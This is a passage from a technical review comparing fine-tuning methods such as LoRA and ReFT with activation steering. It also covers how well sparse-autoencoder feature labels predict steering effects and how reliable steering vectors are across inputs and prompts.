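Adila and colleagues conclude that this term is the only difference between the two expressions, which is a little too strong. For the brackets to be equal, a single Δh would have to satisfy both W_g Δh = ΔW_g h and W_u Δh = ΔW_u h. Each of these has more equations than Δh has entries, so in general no such Δh exists. If anything, this strengthens their argument for editing after the MLP.

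They edit later, after the layer has added the MLP's output to the residual stream. In a small Llama model, the MLP's output was only 40 to 70 per cent as large as the whole block's, so an edit computed from the MLP's output alone leaves out what attention and the earlier layers contributed. The location matters only when the edit depends on the activations at that point. Adding a fixed vector v to the MLP's output has the same effect as adding it to the block's output, because the MLP's output is one term in the sum that makes up the block's.

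### What weights and activations can each express

Even after the whole block, an edit can't copy every weight update, and some edits have no counterpart among updates to the same layer. Adila and colleagues illustrate this with a layer whose input is a single number x and whose output has two components:

(x + F(x), 0)

F is the MLP, which sets negative numbers to zero, so the layer turns 3 into (6, 0) and −3 into (−3, 0). If the task is to output the absolute value of x in the first component, both inputs should give (3, 0).

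Fine-tuning the MLP's output weights can give (x + a₁F(x), a₂F(x)) for any a₁ and a₂. But F(−3) is 0, so no choice of these weights can change the first component for x = −3. It stays at −3 because the residual stream carries x past the MLP.

A linear edit after the block can give (β₁(x + F(x)), β₂(x + F(x))). β₁ would have to be ½ to turn 6 into 3 and −1 to turn −3 into 3, so no single value works. The edit fails because it receives only the sum of x and F(x).

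Fine-tuning and the edit can solve the problem together. Fine-tuning first moves the MLP's output into the second component, which gives (x, F(x)). The edit can then use the two parts separately to compute −x + 2F(x), which is 3 for both inputs. Real fine-tuning also changes attention and other layers, so it can avoid the obstacle in ways that this toy layer can't.

### How close the edit comes to full fine-tuning

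The post-block edit that Adila and colleagues tested is

h + W₂φ(W₁h)

with W₁ and W₂ of rank 8 and a separate edit at every layer. They usually leave out φ, which made little difference in models of 1.7 billion parameters or more. Without it, the formula is almost identical to DiReFT. The table gives the average difference from full fine-tuning, in percentage points, over six benchmarks of commonsense, mathematics and nested list operations.

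| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-block edit | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| LoRA | −2.2 | −1.7 | +0.8 |
| ReFT | −6.5 | −10.9 | −4.7 |

The post-block edit trains about 0.04 per cent of the parameters in these models, a tenth as many as LoRA. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT scored 2.8 points below full fine-tuning and LoRA scored 0.1 points above it. On the same model, the post-block edit beat full fine-tuning on several benchmarks.

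According to the abstract, the method consistently outperforms LoRA, but LoRA scored 1.7 points higher on Qwen 3 4B. LoRA's deficit on Gemma comes entirely from the nested list task, where its five runs had a standard deviation of 9.3 points. On the other five benchmarks, LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning with Gemma.

The cause of the large lead over ReFT is also unclear. Both methods edited every layer with the same number of parameters, but ReFT edited only a few tokens of the prompt, while the post-block formula has no such restriction. The lead may come from editing more tokens rather than from the theory about where in the block to edit.

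The post-block edit also did well in other kinds of training. After reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a small reasoning model with the edit solved 84.7 per cent of the problems, compared with 81.5 per cent with LoRA. Before this training, the model solved only 10.2 per cent, which is oddly low for a model already trained to reason. It probably ran past the limit of about 1,000 tokens or missed the expected answer format, and training mainly fixed those problems. In instruction tuning on Llama 3.1 8B, full fine-tuning won 11.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo, the post-block edit 11.3 and the better LoRA 10.5. The standard errors are about half a point, so these are practically ties.

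Training the edit and a LoRA together should help if the toy example carries over. At first it barely helped, because both learned nearly the same directions. Adila and colleagues then restricted the edit to directions perpendicular to those LoRA uses. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, the restricted edit and LoRA together beat the edit alone and both sizes of LoRA alone four times, by 0.1 to 0.6 points, tied once and lost four times, once by 5 points. The headline gain of 3.8 points is over a rank-8 LoRA on yes-or-no questions. A rank-16 LoRA, which has slightly more parameters than the combined method, came within 0.1 points of it.

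### How much of a weight update is constant

Adila and colleagues also trained a single fixed vector at each layer. On average, it scored about 1.5 to 5 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. So the part of an edit that depends on the input seems to help a little.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, measured that part directly. They trained rank-8 LoRAs on 18 models from 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. If μ is the average hidden state over many inputs, the vector that LoRA adds is

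BAh = BAμ + BA(h − μ)

Only the second term varies with the input. In the earlier example, if the third component averages 4, the first term is (8, 0, 0). For an input whose third component is 5, the second term adds (2, 0, 0).

Replacing each LoRA with its constant term preserved 85 per cent of the improvement on 17 question-answering and classification tasks. Keeping only the varying term preserved 61 per cent, and up to 84 per cent when the researchers removed the constant in other ways, so either part alone can produce most of the improvement on these tasks. The constant mattered more for behaviours such as answering in a particular language or persona, where removing it left only 33 per cent of the improvement.

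They then directly trained one constant vector per layer, which was added at every token. Accuracy averaged 74.6 per cent, compared with 74.5 for LoRA and 62.0 for the unadapted models. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the vectors had about 40,000 parameters and the LoRA 9.2 million. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8 per cent, so its settings were probably not the best.

The two studies disagree less than you would expect from their averages. On Llama 3.1 8B, Adila and colleagues' fixed vectors came within a point of full fine-tuning on three commonsense benchmarks, but trailed it by 4.3 points on GSM8K and 2.8 on another set of maths problems. Gröger and colleagues' tasks mostly have short labelled answers. Part of the improvement on such tasks may come from learning the answer format, which suits a constant vector because it is the same for every question.

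Earlier evidence suggested the same. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) examined LoRAs for tasks in which a model applies what it learned in fine-tuning to very different questions. The vectors that a LoRA added at a single layer were nearly all parallel, even though one of the two test passages was an unrelated description of the Battle of Trafalgar. *Representational Inertia* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' finding that the difference narrow fine-tuning makes to activations works as a steering vector when added back.

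### Steering as a form of adaptation

Ostermann and colleagues don't think steering has to equal fine-tuning to count as adaptation. They define adaptation by its result, as any systematic method that reliably changes a model's behaviour to meet new requirements. They compare methods on eight criteria:

- reliability, or stable behaviour across repeated trials and similar inputs
- generalisation to settings absent from training
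- specificity, or leaving other behaviour alone
- efficiency in computing
- efficiency in data
- composability, or whether several adaptations work together
- usability
- reversibility

They rate steering well on specificity and reversibility, whether the vector comes from a difference in means, from training or from an SAE. Difference-in-means vectors also rate well on both kinds of efficiency, while SAE vectors rate badly because the SAE has to be trained first. Composability and usability get mixed ratings for all three. The researchers call the ratings indicative because they summarise other people's results rather than a common experiment.

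The good rating for specificity is questionable, since Xu and colleagues found that stronger edits reliably reduce utility. Ostermann and colleagues themselves warn that an edit aimed at one attribute may change others. Their advice on choosing a method depends less on the ratings. They recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be permanent and apply everywhere, using prompts for quick experiments, and editing activations when the change should be temporary or depend on the context.

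### Where the equivalence stops

The first-order argument holds only for small changes. Suppose a LoRA applied at strength s shifts one component of a hidden state by 2s + 3s². The first-order estimate of the shift is 2s. At s = 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 and the true shift is 0.23, but at full strength, s = 1, the estimate is 2 and the true shift is 5.

Converting a weight edit into a steering vector can lose much of its effect. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) turned LoRAs for three writing styles into steering vectors by calculating how fast the hidden state changes as the LoRA's strength rises from zero, averaged over many prompts. At one layer, the vectors produced the intended styles 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with 27.4 per cent for contrastive activation addition and 78.2 per cent for the LoRAs themselves, which were active at every layer. Part of the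 gap between the vectors and the LoRAs comes from this difference in the number of layers. Some of the rest comes from the hidden states' nonlinear response to the LoRA's strength, since an extra training step that made the response more linear raised the vectors' score to 46.4 per cent.

Trained vectors avoid this approximation because training optimises them at the strength they will run at, but they still work only near that strength. In Gröger and colleagues' tests, a vector kept at least 90 per cent of its effect between 0.8 and 1.34 times the trained strength, and lost half of it below 0.61 or above 1.86 times.

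The equivalence also assumes that the edit applies at every token, as a changed weight does. A steering program can instead edit only the prompt, or a single word of it, which a permanent weight change can't do. Which tokens matter depends on the task. On six tasks, Gröger and colleagues found that LoRA kept 83 per cent of its benefit when it was on only while the model read the input, and 12 per cent when it was on only for the answer. LoReFT's poor arithmetic results suggest that editing only the prompt may not be enough on tasks with long written solutions. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) works out when editing one token placed before the text affects a later token exactly as a prompt would. The required edit depends on that later token's hidden state, so an edit that matches the prompt's effect at one position needn't match it at the next.

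The clearest limit of editing activations is in adding new knowledge. *ExpertSteer* (2025) argues that vectors taken from a model's own activations can only use what the model already knows, so it takes them from a stronger model. Gröger and colleagues tested the limit with arbitrary rules (a letter cipher and a made-up table of words) that the models could learn only from the adaptation data. LoRA's constant term preserved 74 per cent of the improvement on these rules, compared with 92 per cent on rules the models could already follow, such as repeating the last word. But vectors trained directly on the arbitrary rules did as well as LoRA, so a vector can evidently store some new information.

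They also repeated the comparison on saved copies of OLMo 2 7B from different points in its original training. After 9 billion tokens, LoRA got the model to write in at least 40 of 42 non-Latin scripts, while the fixed vectors worked for only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the vectors worked for 38 to 41.

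## Whether a feature's label predicts what steering with it does

The main argument for steering with SAE features is that other people can read the edit before anyone runs it. This only helps if they can predict the edit's effect from the feature's label. The label is based on passages where the feature is already active, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction to the model's activations on text where the feature is usually inactive.

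A feature's label describes when the SAE's encoder gives a high reading, but steering uses only the decoder's vector for that feature. The encoder uses a different vector because it detects the concept, while the decoder writes it back. Suppose concept A lies along (1, 0) and concept B along (0.6, 0.8). A hidden state with A at strength a and B at strength b is then (a + 0.6b, 0.8b). Its dot product with A's own direction is a + 0.6b, which wrongly includes some of B. Its dot product with (1, −0.75) is exactly a, because the two contributions from B cancel. The best encoder vector for A is therefore (1, −0.75), while the decoder's vector should be (1, 0).

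Even if both vectors are perfect, a feature's label may not describe the effect of steering with it, because later layers still have to turn the hidden state into a prediction. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) describe a layer-8 feature that is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The label correctly described what the feature represents, but a reader would have expected the model to write "primary".

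### Input scores and output scores

Arad and colleagues measure the two roles separately. They first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the model's final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, and keep the top 20. These are the tokens the feature would promote if no later layer changed its effect.

The input score compares this list with the text that activates the feature. Each of 20 to 100 strongly activating sentences contributes the token on which the feature is most active, and the score is the share of those tokens that are on the list.

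The output score tests whether the feature really promotes the listed tokens. They run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then find the listed token that ranks highest in the model's predictions and compute

(1 − rank ÷ vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is this value minus the same value without the edit, and the value without the edit is close to zero for a neutral prompt. The score takes about six seconds per feature to compute on one graphics processor. The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. A layer-22 feature for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, so after the edit the model gives a hair-related word a probability of about 81 per cent. When steered with this feature at a moderate strength, the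 model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored high on both.

Most of the features that promote their listed tokens most strongly are active on different tokens, so a label based on the activating tokens is likely to leave out the effect of steering. Features with high scores on both measures can also have unexpected effects. One of them is active on "contact" and has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write about "lenses".

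Removing features with low output scores improved steering. With the strictest threshold, a 20-token continuation contained 1.1 to 1.4 of the feature's listed tokens on average, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without filtering. Removing the same number of features at random didn't help. But the output score and this test use the same tokens, so some improvement was almost guaranteed. AxBench is a better test because its judge looks for the concept named in the label. The table gives Arad and colleagues' AxBench scores for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

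| Features kept | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| At least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| At least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| At least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but that figure compares their filtered scores with AxBench's published ones, 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering improved steering by 86 per cent at layer 20 and 21 per cent at layer 31 compared with their own unfiltered scores.

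Their unfiltered scores are higher than AxBench's, perhaps partly because they calculated them differently. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini, drew some instructions from other datasets, and averaged the ratings for each concept before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer gets 2 for the concept, 0 for the instruction and 2 for fluency, and another gets 0, 2 and 2. AxBench takes each answer's harmonic mean first, which is 0 for both, so the average is 0. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2.

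Filtering also changes which concepts the test includes, because it drops concepts whose features steer badly instead of finding better features for them. In the random sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60 per cent of features. The public leaderboard that Wu and colleagues maintain lists the filtered features at 0.508, just behind ReFT-r1, but ReFT-r1 had to handle every concept. The output score is therefore useful for deciding whether a particular feature is worth trying, but less useful to someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept.

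### Whether better labels go with better steering

Arad and colleagues' input score concerns single tokens, not the verbal descriptions used as labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the labels directly in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). They trained 90 SAEs, each with 16,000 features, on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

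An SAE's interpretability score comes from the usual check on labels, in which a language model uses a feature's label to predict which new passages activate it. The score is the average share of correct predictions over 1,000 features. The SAE's steering score comes from applying the AxBench procedure to 100 of those features, with ten instructions and six steering strengths.

Kendall's coefficient for the two rankings was 0.298, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The coefficient is the share of pairs of SAEs that both scores rank the same way minus the share they rank in opposite ways. In a randomly chosen pair of these SAEs, the one with the more accurate labels also steers better about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the scores were unrelated.

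The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs. The coefficient was 0.54 at about 50 active features per token, 0.35 at 80, 0.18 at both 160 and 320, and slightly negative at 520 and 820. Only the coefficient of 0.54 is statistically significant. The average across the six sparsity levels was 0.17, with an interval that includes zero, so some of the overall relationship may arise because sparser SAEs do better on both measures.

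The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't directly test whether an accurate label on one feature predicts that feature's effect. A steering score can also be low either because the label is wrong or because the feature barely influences the output. To identify features with little influence, Wang and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't use labels. They amplify a feature and measure the change in token confidence, which they define as the average of −log p over the k most probable next tokens.

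If k is 2 and the top two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.3, the value is 0.95. If amplifying the feature changes them to 0.9 and 0.05, the value rises to 1.55. Wang and colleagues interpret a rise as a loss of confidence, but in this example the model has become more confident. The mistake doesn't affect which features they select, because they rank features by the size of the change and ignore its sign.

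Choosing features this way improved steering scores by 52.5 per cent on average compared with choosing them by output score. Wang and colleagues tried several tiers of the ranking for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which may account for part of the gain. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero and sometimes negative. Their conclusion that interpretability is irrelevant to steering for the most effective features is too strong. According to their outline of the method, this correlation uses each SAE's gain from selection, and an SAE that steered well to begin with has less to gain.

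Liu and colleagues found that a feature's direction may also help predict how well it steers. Features whose directions were similar to that of a linear probe for the target behaviour tended to steer about equally well.

### Labels from forum tags

Jørgensen and Hansen give the best evidence that labels can predict effects. They suspected that AxBench had tested SAEs with poor labels, so they replaced the automatic descriptions with tags that people had chosen. Their method has five steps:

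1. Collect posts from a Stack Exchange forum, such as sports, cooking or law, together with the tags that users gave them.
2. For each feature and post, compute the share of tokens on which the feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
3. Score every combination of feature and tag by how well the predictions match the real tags, using the best threshold for each.
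4. Discard tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001.
5. Keep the 50 highest-scoring pairs.

The score in step 3 is a calibrated F1. An ordinary F1 score is 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of tagged posts the feature catches, FP the number of untagged posts it flags by mistake, and FN the number of tagged posts it misses. Common tags get higher F1 scores than rare ones even if the features are equally good detectors. The calibrated version corrects for this by multiplying FP by a weight:

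w = (1 − π₀)π ÷ (π₀(1 − π))

Here π is the share of posts with the tag and π₀ is a fixed reference share, which Jørgensen and Hansen set at 0.001. The result is the F1 score the feature would get if one post in a thousand had the tag.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag "baseball". One feature is active on 60 of them and on 50 other posts, while a second is active on only 30 of them and on one other post. Their ordinary F1 scores are 0.57 and 0.46. The calibrated score counts each false positive about 10 times, which changes the scores to 0.18 and 0.43 and ranks the second feature higher. The method therefore favors features that are active almost exclusively on their topic, even if they miss many posts about it.

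They then clamped each chosen feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and scored the answers with AxBench's three ratings. For each feature they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions, and used cross-validation to choose the strength on some instructions and test it on others. They tuned the method on layer 32 and seven forums, and kept layer 17 and four other forums for testing.

On several forums, the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA. As a check, Jørgensen and Hansen steered with 100 random features under their automatic labels, and these did about as badly as in AxBench. Prompting still had the highest overall scores, but prompting and steering scored almost the same on the concept rating alone.

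Some answers directly reflected the clamped feature's label. With the "China" feature clamped, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With the "alcohol" feature clamped, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly.

Surprisingly, leaving out the output score made steering only a little worse, even though the remaining method chooses features and labels entirely by when the features are active. So labels based on activations can predict the effects of steering, at least for these features. When Jørgensen and Hansen restored the chosen features' automatic labels, those features still steered better than random ones. The method therefore helps both by finding features that steer well and by labelling them better.

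The comparison with LoRA is weaker than it looks because the two studies chose their concepts differently. AxBench fixed its concepts before testing every method on all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen searched a dictionary of 131,072 features for those that best matched some tag, and tested at most 550 pairs per layer across the 11 forums. A developer who wants a particular concept may find no feature that matches it.

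The concepts were also easier, since tags such as "baseball" are short and familiar, while AxBench's labels are often longer and more technical. Prompting also scored higher on the tags than on AxBench's labels. The LoRA scores come from the original benchmark, and a LoRA trained on the tags would probably have done better. LoReFT clearly outperformed LoRA on this model in AxBench.

Jørgensen and Hansen suggest another reason why SAEs did better in their tests. They chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas they write that AxBench used one strength for all features. Their description of AxBench appears to be wrong, since Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength "independently for every concept" and plot the distribution of these strengths in their appendix. A smaller difference remains, because AxBench used only five instructions to choose each strength and may often have missed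 the best one.

They also think the judge was sometimes too strict. With a "training" feature clamped, the model filled a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth, and the judge gave the concept a 0. With an "ornithology" feature clamped, the model described Walt Disney as a mousy-looking bird who grew up among finches, and the judge again gave a 0. Both scores are arguably wrong, though the first example also shows how loosely a correct label can describe the output. In a small trial, Danish students rated some aspects of the answers more generously than the judge did, but the results didn't clearly show that the judge favoured one method over another.

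The method failed on Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, and the reason is unclear. On Gemma, making the SAEs sparser had little effect on steering. This doesn't fit well with Wang and colleagues' finding that interpretability and steering were most closely linked in sparse SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model and recommend it more for research than for products.

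### One feature at several strengths

People usually check a label by steering with the feature once, at a typical strength, and seeing whether the output fits the label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that a single test can mislead. They varied the strength over a wide range and compared steering with one feature, with several features together, and with random directions. Most experiments used Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B, and one control also used Llama 3.1 8B.

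One Qwen feature is active when the model outputs a disclaimer that it is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5 per cent of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. At a strength of +500, the answers read like the writing of a contemplative philosopher, and at +1,000 they contained no disclaimers, although the label suggests that amplifying the feature would produce more. These are large edits, since the average hidden state at this layer has a length of about 1,600. A similar feature in Gemma made the model refer to itself as a collective "we" at a strength of −200.

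They conclude that the label describes when the feature is active, but not what its direction controls. The Gemma example supports this well, because the text stayed coherent by every measure they used. The Qwen example is weaker, since only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. They also screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other coherent switch of this kind. They attribute this to the poor quality of Qwen's text at the steering strengths needed to change its style, so the screen doesn't show how common such switches are.

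Their second experiment matters more for anyone who reviews a list of edits. They used three Qwen features with labels about philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos. When they suppressed any one of these at a strength of −500, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup or explain how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at that strength reduced its answers to both requests to sentences full of placeholder words, which a reviewer would not have predicted from the labels.

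The combined edit is larger than each single one, so random directions that distorted the hidden states by the same amount served as a control. Placeholder text appeared in 7 of 72 answers with the three features suppressed, and in 6 of 2,400 with random directions. The damage therefore depends on the particular directions as well as on the size of the edit. The random directions still reduced the variety of words in the answers by about a third.

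The experiments also found that the usual checks for broken text, which look for loops and unusual lengths, detected no problems at some settings where the variety of words had fallen to a third of its normal level. A study that relies on these checks could count badly damaged text as successful steering.

### Features that differ between training runs

A label describes a feature in one SAE, and another SAE may not have that feature. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on Llama 3 8B using the same data but different random starting values, and only about 30 per cent of the features in one had a match in another. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report this result and investigate one cause of the mismatch.

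In many models, a few components of the hidden state take very large values on certain tokens, often the first one in the text. Because of these massive activations, a single direction can account for 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the hidden states. An SAE has to reconstruct this direction accurately, but it can do so in many ways.

Suppose the direction is (1, 0) and the hidden state has a value of 100 along it. One feature with the direction (1, 0) and an activation of 100 can represent this. So can two features with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each with an activation of 62.5, because they add up to (100, 0). The TopK SAEs that Delisle and Tan used limit how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so training does little to favor the single feature over the pair. The features it learns depend on the random starting values.

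These features look very important when researchers test them by removal. In the example, removing the first of the pair leaves (50, −37.5). The second component should be zero, but nothing now cancels the remaining feature. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much worse the model's predictions became when they removed each one, and looked for matches in separately trained SAEs. They counted two features as a match if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 7B, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 top-ranked features had no match, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

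Their correction removes the dominant direction from the hidden states before training the SAE and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recur from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. Penalising the size of the activations also works, and raised the share on GPT-2 from 6.4 to 94.9 per cent. In the example, the penalty favours the single feature because its activation is 100, while the pair's activations total 125.

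The same effect makes SAEs look more accurate than they are. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96 per cent of the total variance but only two thirds of the variance outside the dominant direction.

Massive activations probably don't explain the poor steering results in AxBench, because it tests Gemma 2 models, which are much less affected. Even without the correction, about 87 per cent of the most important features recurred in the 2B model and about 92 per cent in the 9B model. The correction also leaves most of the general instability in place, since the share of features that recur over whole dictionaries is still between 44 and 68 per cent.

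A feature that appears in only one SAE can still have an accurate label and a predictable effect. But the features listed for an edit may not be the model's own basic concepts, since another SAE training run would have produced a partly different list.

### Whether AI agents can find features that steer

Searching a dictionary of 131,072 features is tedious for people, so it would be useful if AI agents could do it. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents on 20 concepts, such as Portuguese, tax filing and drug dosing, in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. An agent writes texts that do and don't contain the concept, sees which features are active on them, compares candidates and submits one feature. Agents can't try steering during the search, so the benchmark tests how well they can choose a steering feature from activations alone.

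The activation score measures how well the chosen feature separates new texts about the concept from other texts, some deliberately confusing. It ranges from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect separation. For steering, a language model rates the steered text's relevance to the concept from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain in this rating over the unsteered model or steering with a random direction, whichever did better, as a percentage of the full scale.

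| Feature chosen by | Activation | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 90.1 | 31.5 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that detect a concept, but the features the agents found steered only about half as well. On the judge's scale, the best agent's features raised relevance by about 1.3 points, while the experts' features raised it by 2.3. Tan and colleagues found that agents often misread their measurements or confused a document's format with its subject.

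The difference in steering between the agents' and experts' features may not reflect a difference in skill. Some of the expert features come from public steering presets, so people may already have known that they steer well. The evaluators also limited the agents' features to strengths that kept the text coherent, but used a fixed strength for the experts' features. A fairer test of the agents would let them steer with their candidate features before choosing one.

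## How reliable steering is and what else it changes

A good average score can hide several problems. An edit may have no effect on many inputs and shift the model's behaviour the wrong way on others. It may stop working when the prompt changes, or change behaviour it was not meant to affect. Developers would like to know about such failures before they run the edit. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with up to 14 billion parameters, though one study tested a commercial model.

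### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported averages. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each input. They applied contrastive activation addition to 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they took the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted the logit of the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a straight line to the results, and defined the question's steerability as the slope of that line.

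Suppose the difference for one question is −1 at a strength of −1, 0.5 at 0 and 2 at +1. The slope is 1.5. For another question, the differences at the same strengths are 1, 0.5 and 0, which gives a slope of −0.5. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector seems to work, even though it moves the difference for the second question the wrong way.

On several behaviours, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. A negative slope doesn't always mean a different answer, since a model whose difference falls from 3 to 2.5 still picks the same option. But a vector that moves almost half the inputs the wrong way probably doesn't represent the intended behaviour.

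The answer format caused some of the variation. Tan and colleagues balanced the answer letters A and B in their training examples. Even so, the corrigibility vector worked better when the desired answer was B, and a vector for the model's awareness of being a language model worked better when it was A. For many behaviours, most of the variation was unexplained. Steerability depended more on the behaviour than on the model, and its rank correlation across behaviours was 0.77 between Llama and Qwen.

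In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of the training examples that predict how well steering works. They used 36 similar datasets and only one model, Llama 2 7B. They first tested seven ways of writing the training prompts, with and without instructions, worked examples and a filled-in answer. All seven shifted the model toward the intended behaviour on average, and none was clearly best. Steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent across datasets. Vectors made from the same questions with different prompts worked about equally well, even though their cosine similarities were as low as 0.07. This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that very different refusal vectors act through nearly the same circuit.

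Two properties did predict success. One is how closely the differences between positive and negative examples point in the same direction. Braun and colleagues measure this as the average cosine similarity between each difference and the steering vector. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the vector is (3, 0) and the similarity is 0.95. If they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32, because most of each difference cancels in the average. The other property is d′, the measure of separation between the two groups that Hundia and colleagues use to choose layers. Steering had larger effects on datasets with high values and moved fewer questions the wrong way. The two measures correlate, so they may largely reflect the same thing. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) again finds that both are statistically significant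 predictors.

Steering free text is harder than steering answers to multiple-choice questions, which test a single token. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (*When is Your LLM Steerable?*, 2026) steered three chat models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, from using emojis to speaking as a caring peer. A language model sorted 1.4 million answers into those that lacked the concept, those that succeeded, and those that no longer answered the prompt coherently. Between 11 and 23 per cent succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector.

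Those averages include strengths that were far too weak or too strong, so a developer who tunes the strength should do better. But the strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength was enough to go from no effect to incoherent text.

Fan and colleagues had the least success with surface features such as emojis and capital letters. But in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested 36 writing styles on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that bullet points and capital letters were among the easiest to produce, while rhyme, screenplays and tweets were among the hardest. They tuned the layer and strength for each style, so perhaps surface features can be steered, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

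### New prompts and new tasks

Tan and colleagues tested whether vectors made with plain prompts still worked when system or user messages encouraging or discouraging the behaviour were added. Behaviours that were steerable with the original prompts usually remained so, although the average effect was smaller. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Vectors transferred somewhat less well when the added message had changed the unsteered model's behaviour a lot. This is a drawback because developers often steer to get behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

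Subbiah and colleagues tested steering vectors on new tasks, which is a bigger change than a new system message. They made the vectors from short questions, such as how to get better at public speaking, then used them when the model wrote summaries and emails. Many styles became weaker, especially in summaries, though the tweet style became much stronger. The judge also changed, from GPT-4.1-mini on a 100-point scale to GPT-4o on a five-point scale, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also tried several ways of combining up to four vectors. As they added vectors, the styles became weaker with every method, and the text became less coherent.

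Developers usually have to choose one steering strength and keep it. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four steering methods under this constraint. They chose each method's strength on separate data, then tested whether the edit worked, whether it preserved general abilities, and whether it survived changes to the prompt. Their published comparison for refusal covers two methods on four models. All eight combinations failed the first test, which required a large enough effect, a high enough final score and consistent results. Even so, contrastive activation addition raised Gemma 7B's accuracy on the refusal questions from 32 to 54 per cent.

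Steering failed most in this benchmark when Ding and colleagues rewrote the questions in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. The steered models gave the desired answer a probability of only 0.46 to 0.51, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options. The models probably couldn't read the questions, so this result is the benchmark's least convincing evidence that steering is unreliable. Role-playing instructions and new templates had much smaller effects, and sometimes made steering work better.

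Letting the edit vary more with the input may help. In *Where to Steer* (2026), choosing a layer for each input beat a fixed layer in nearly all tests with changed prompts and free-text answers. The exceptions all involved truthfulness in Qwen 1.5 14B, and in those the two methods' confidence intervals overlapped.

### Effects on other behaviour

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure side effects systematically. The researchers steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 SAE features related to social bias and politics. At strengths between −5 and 5 on the study's own scale, general knowledge scores changed little for any of the features, but stronger steering damaged the model.

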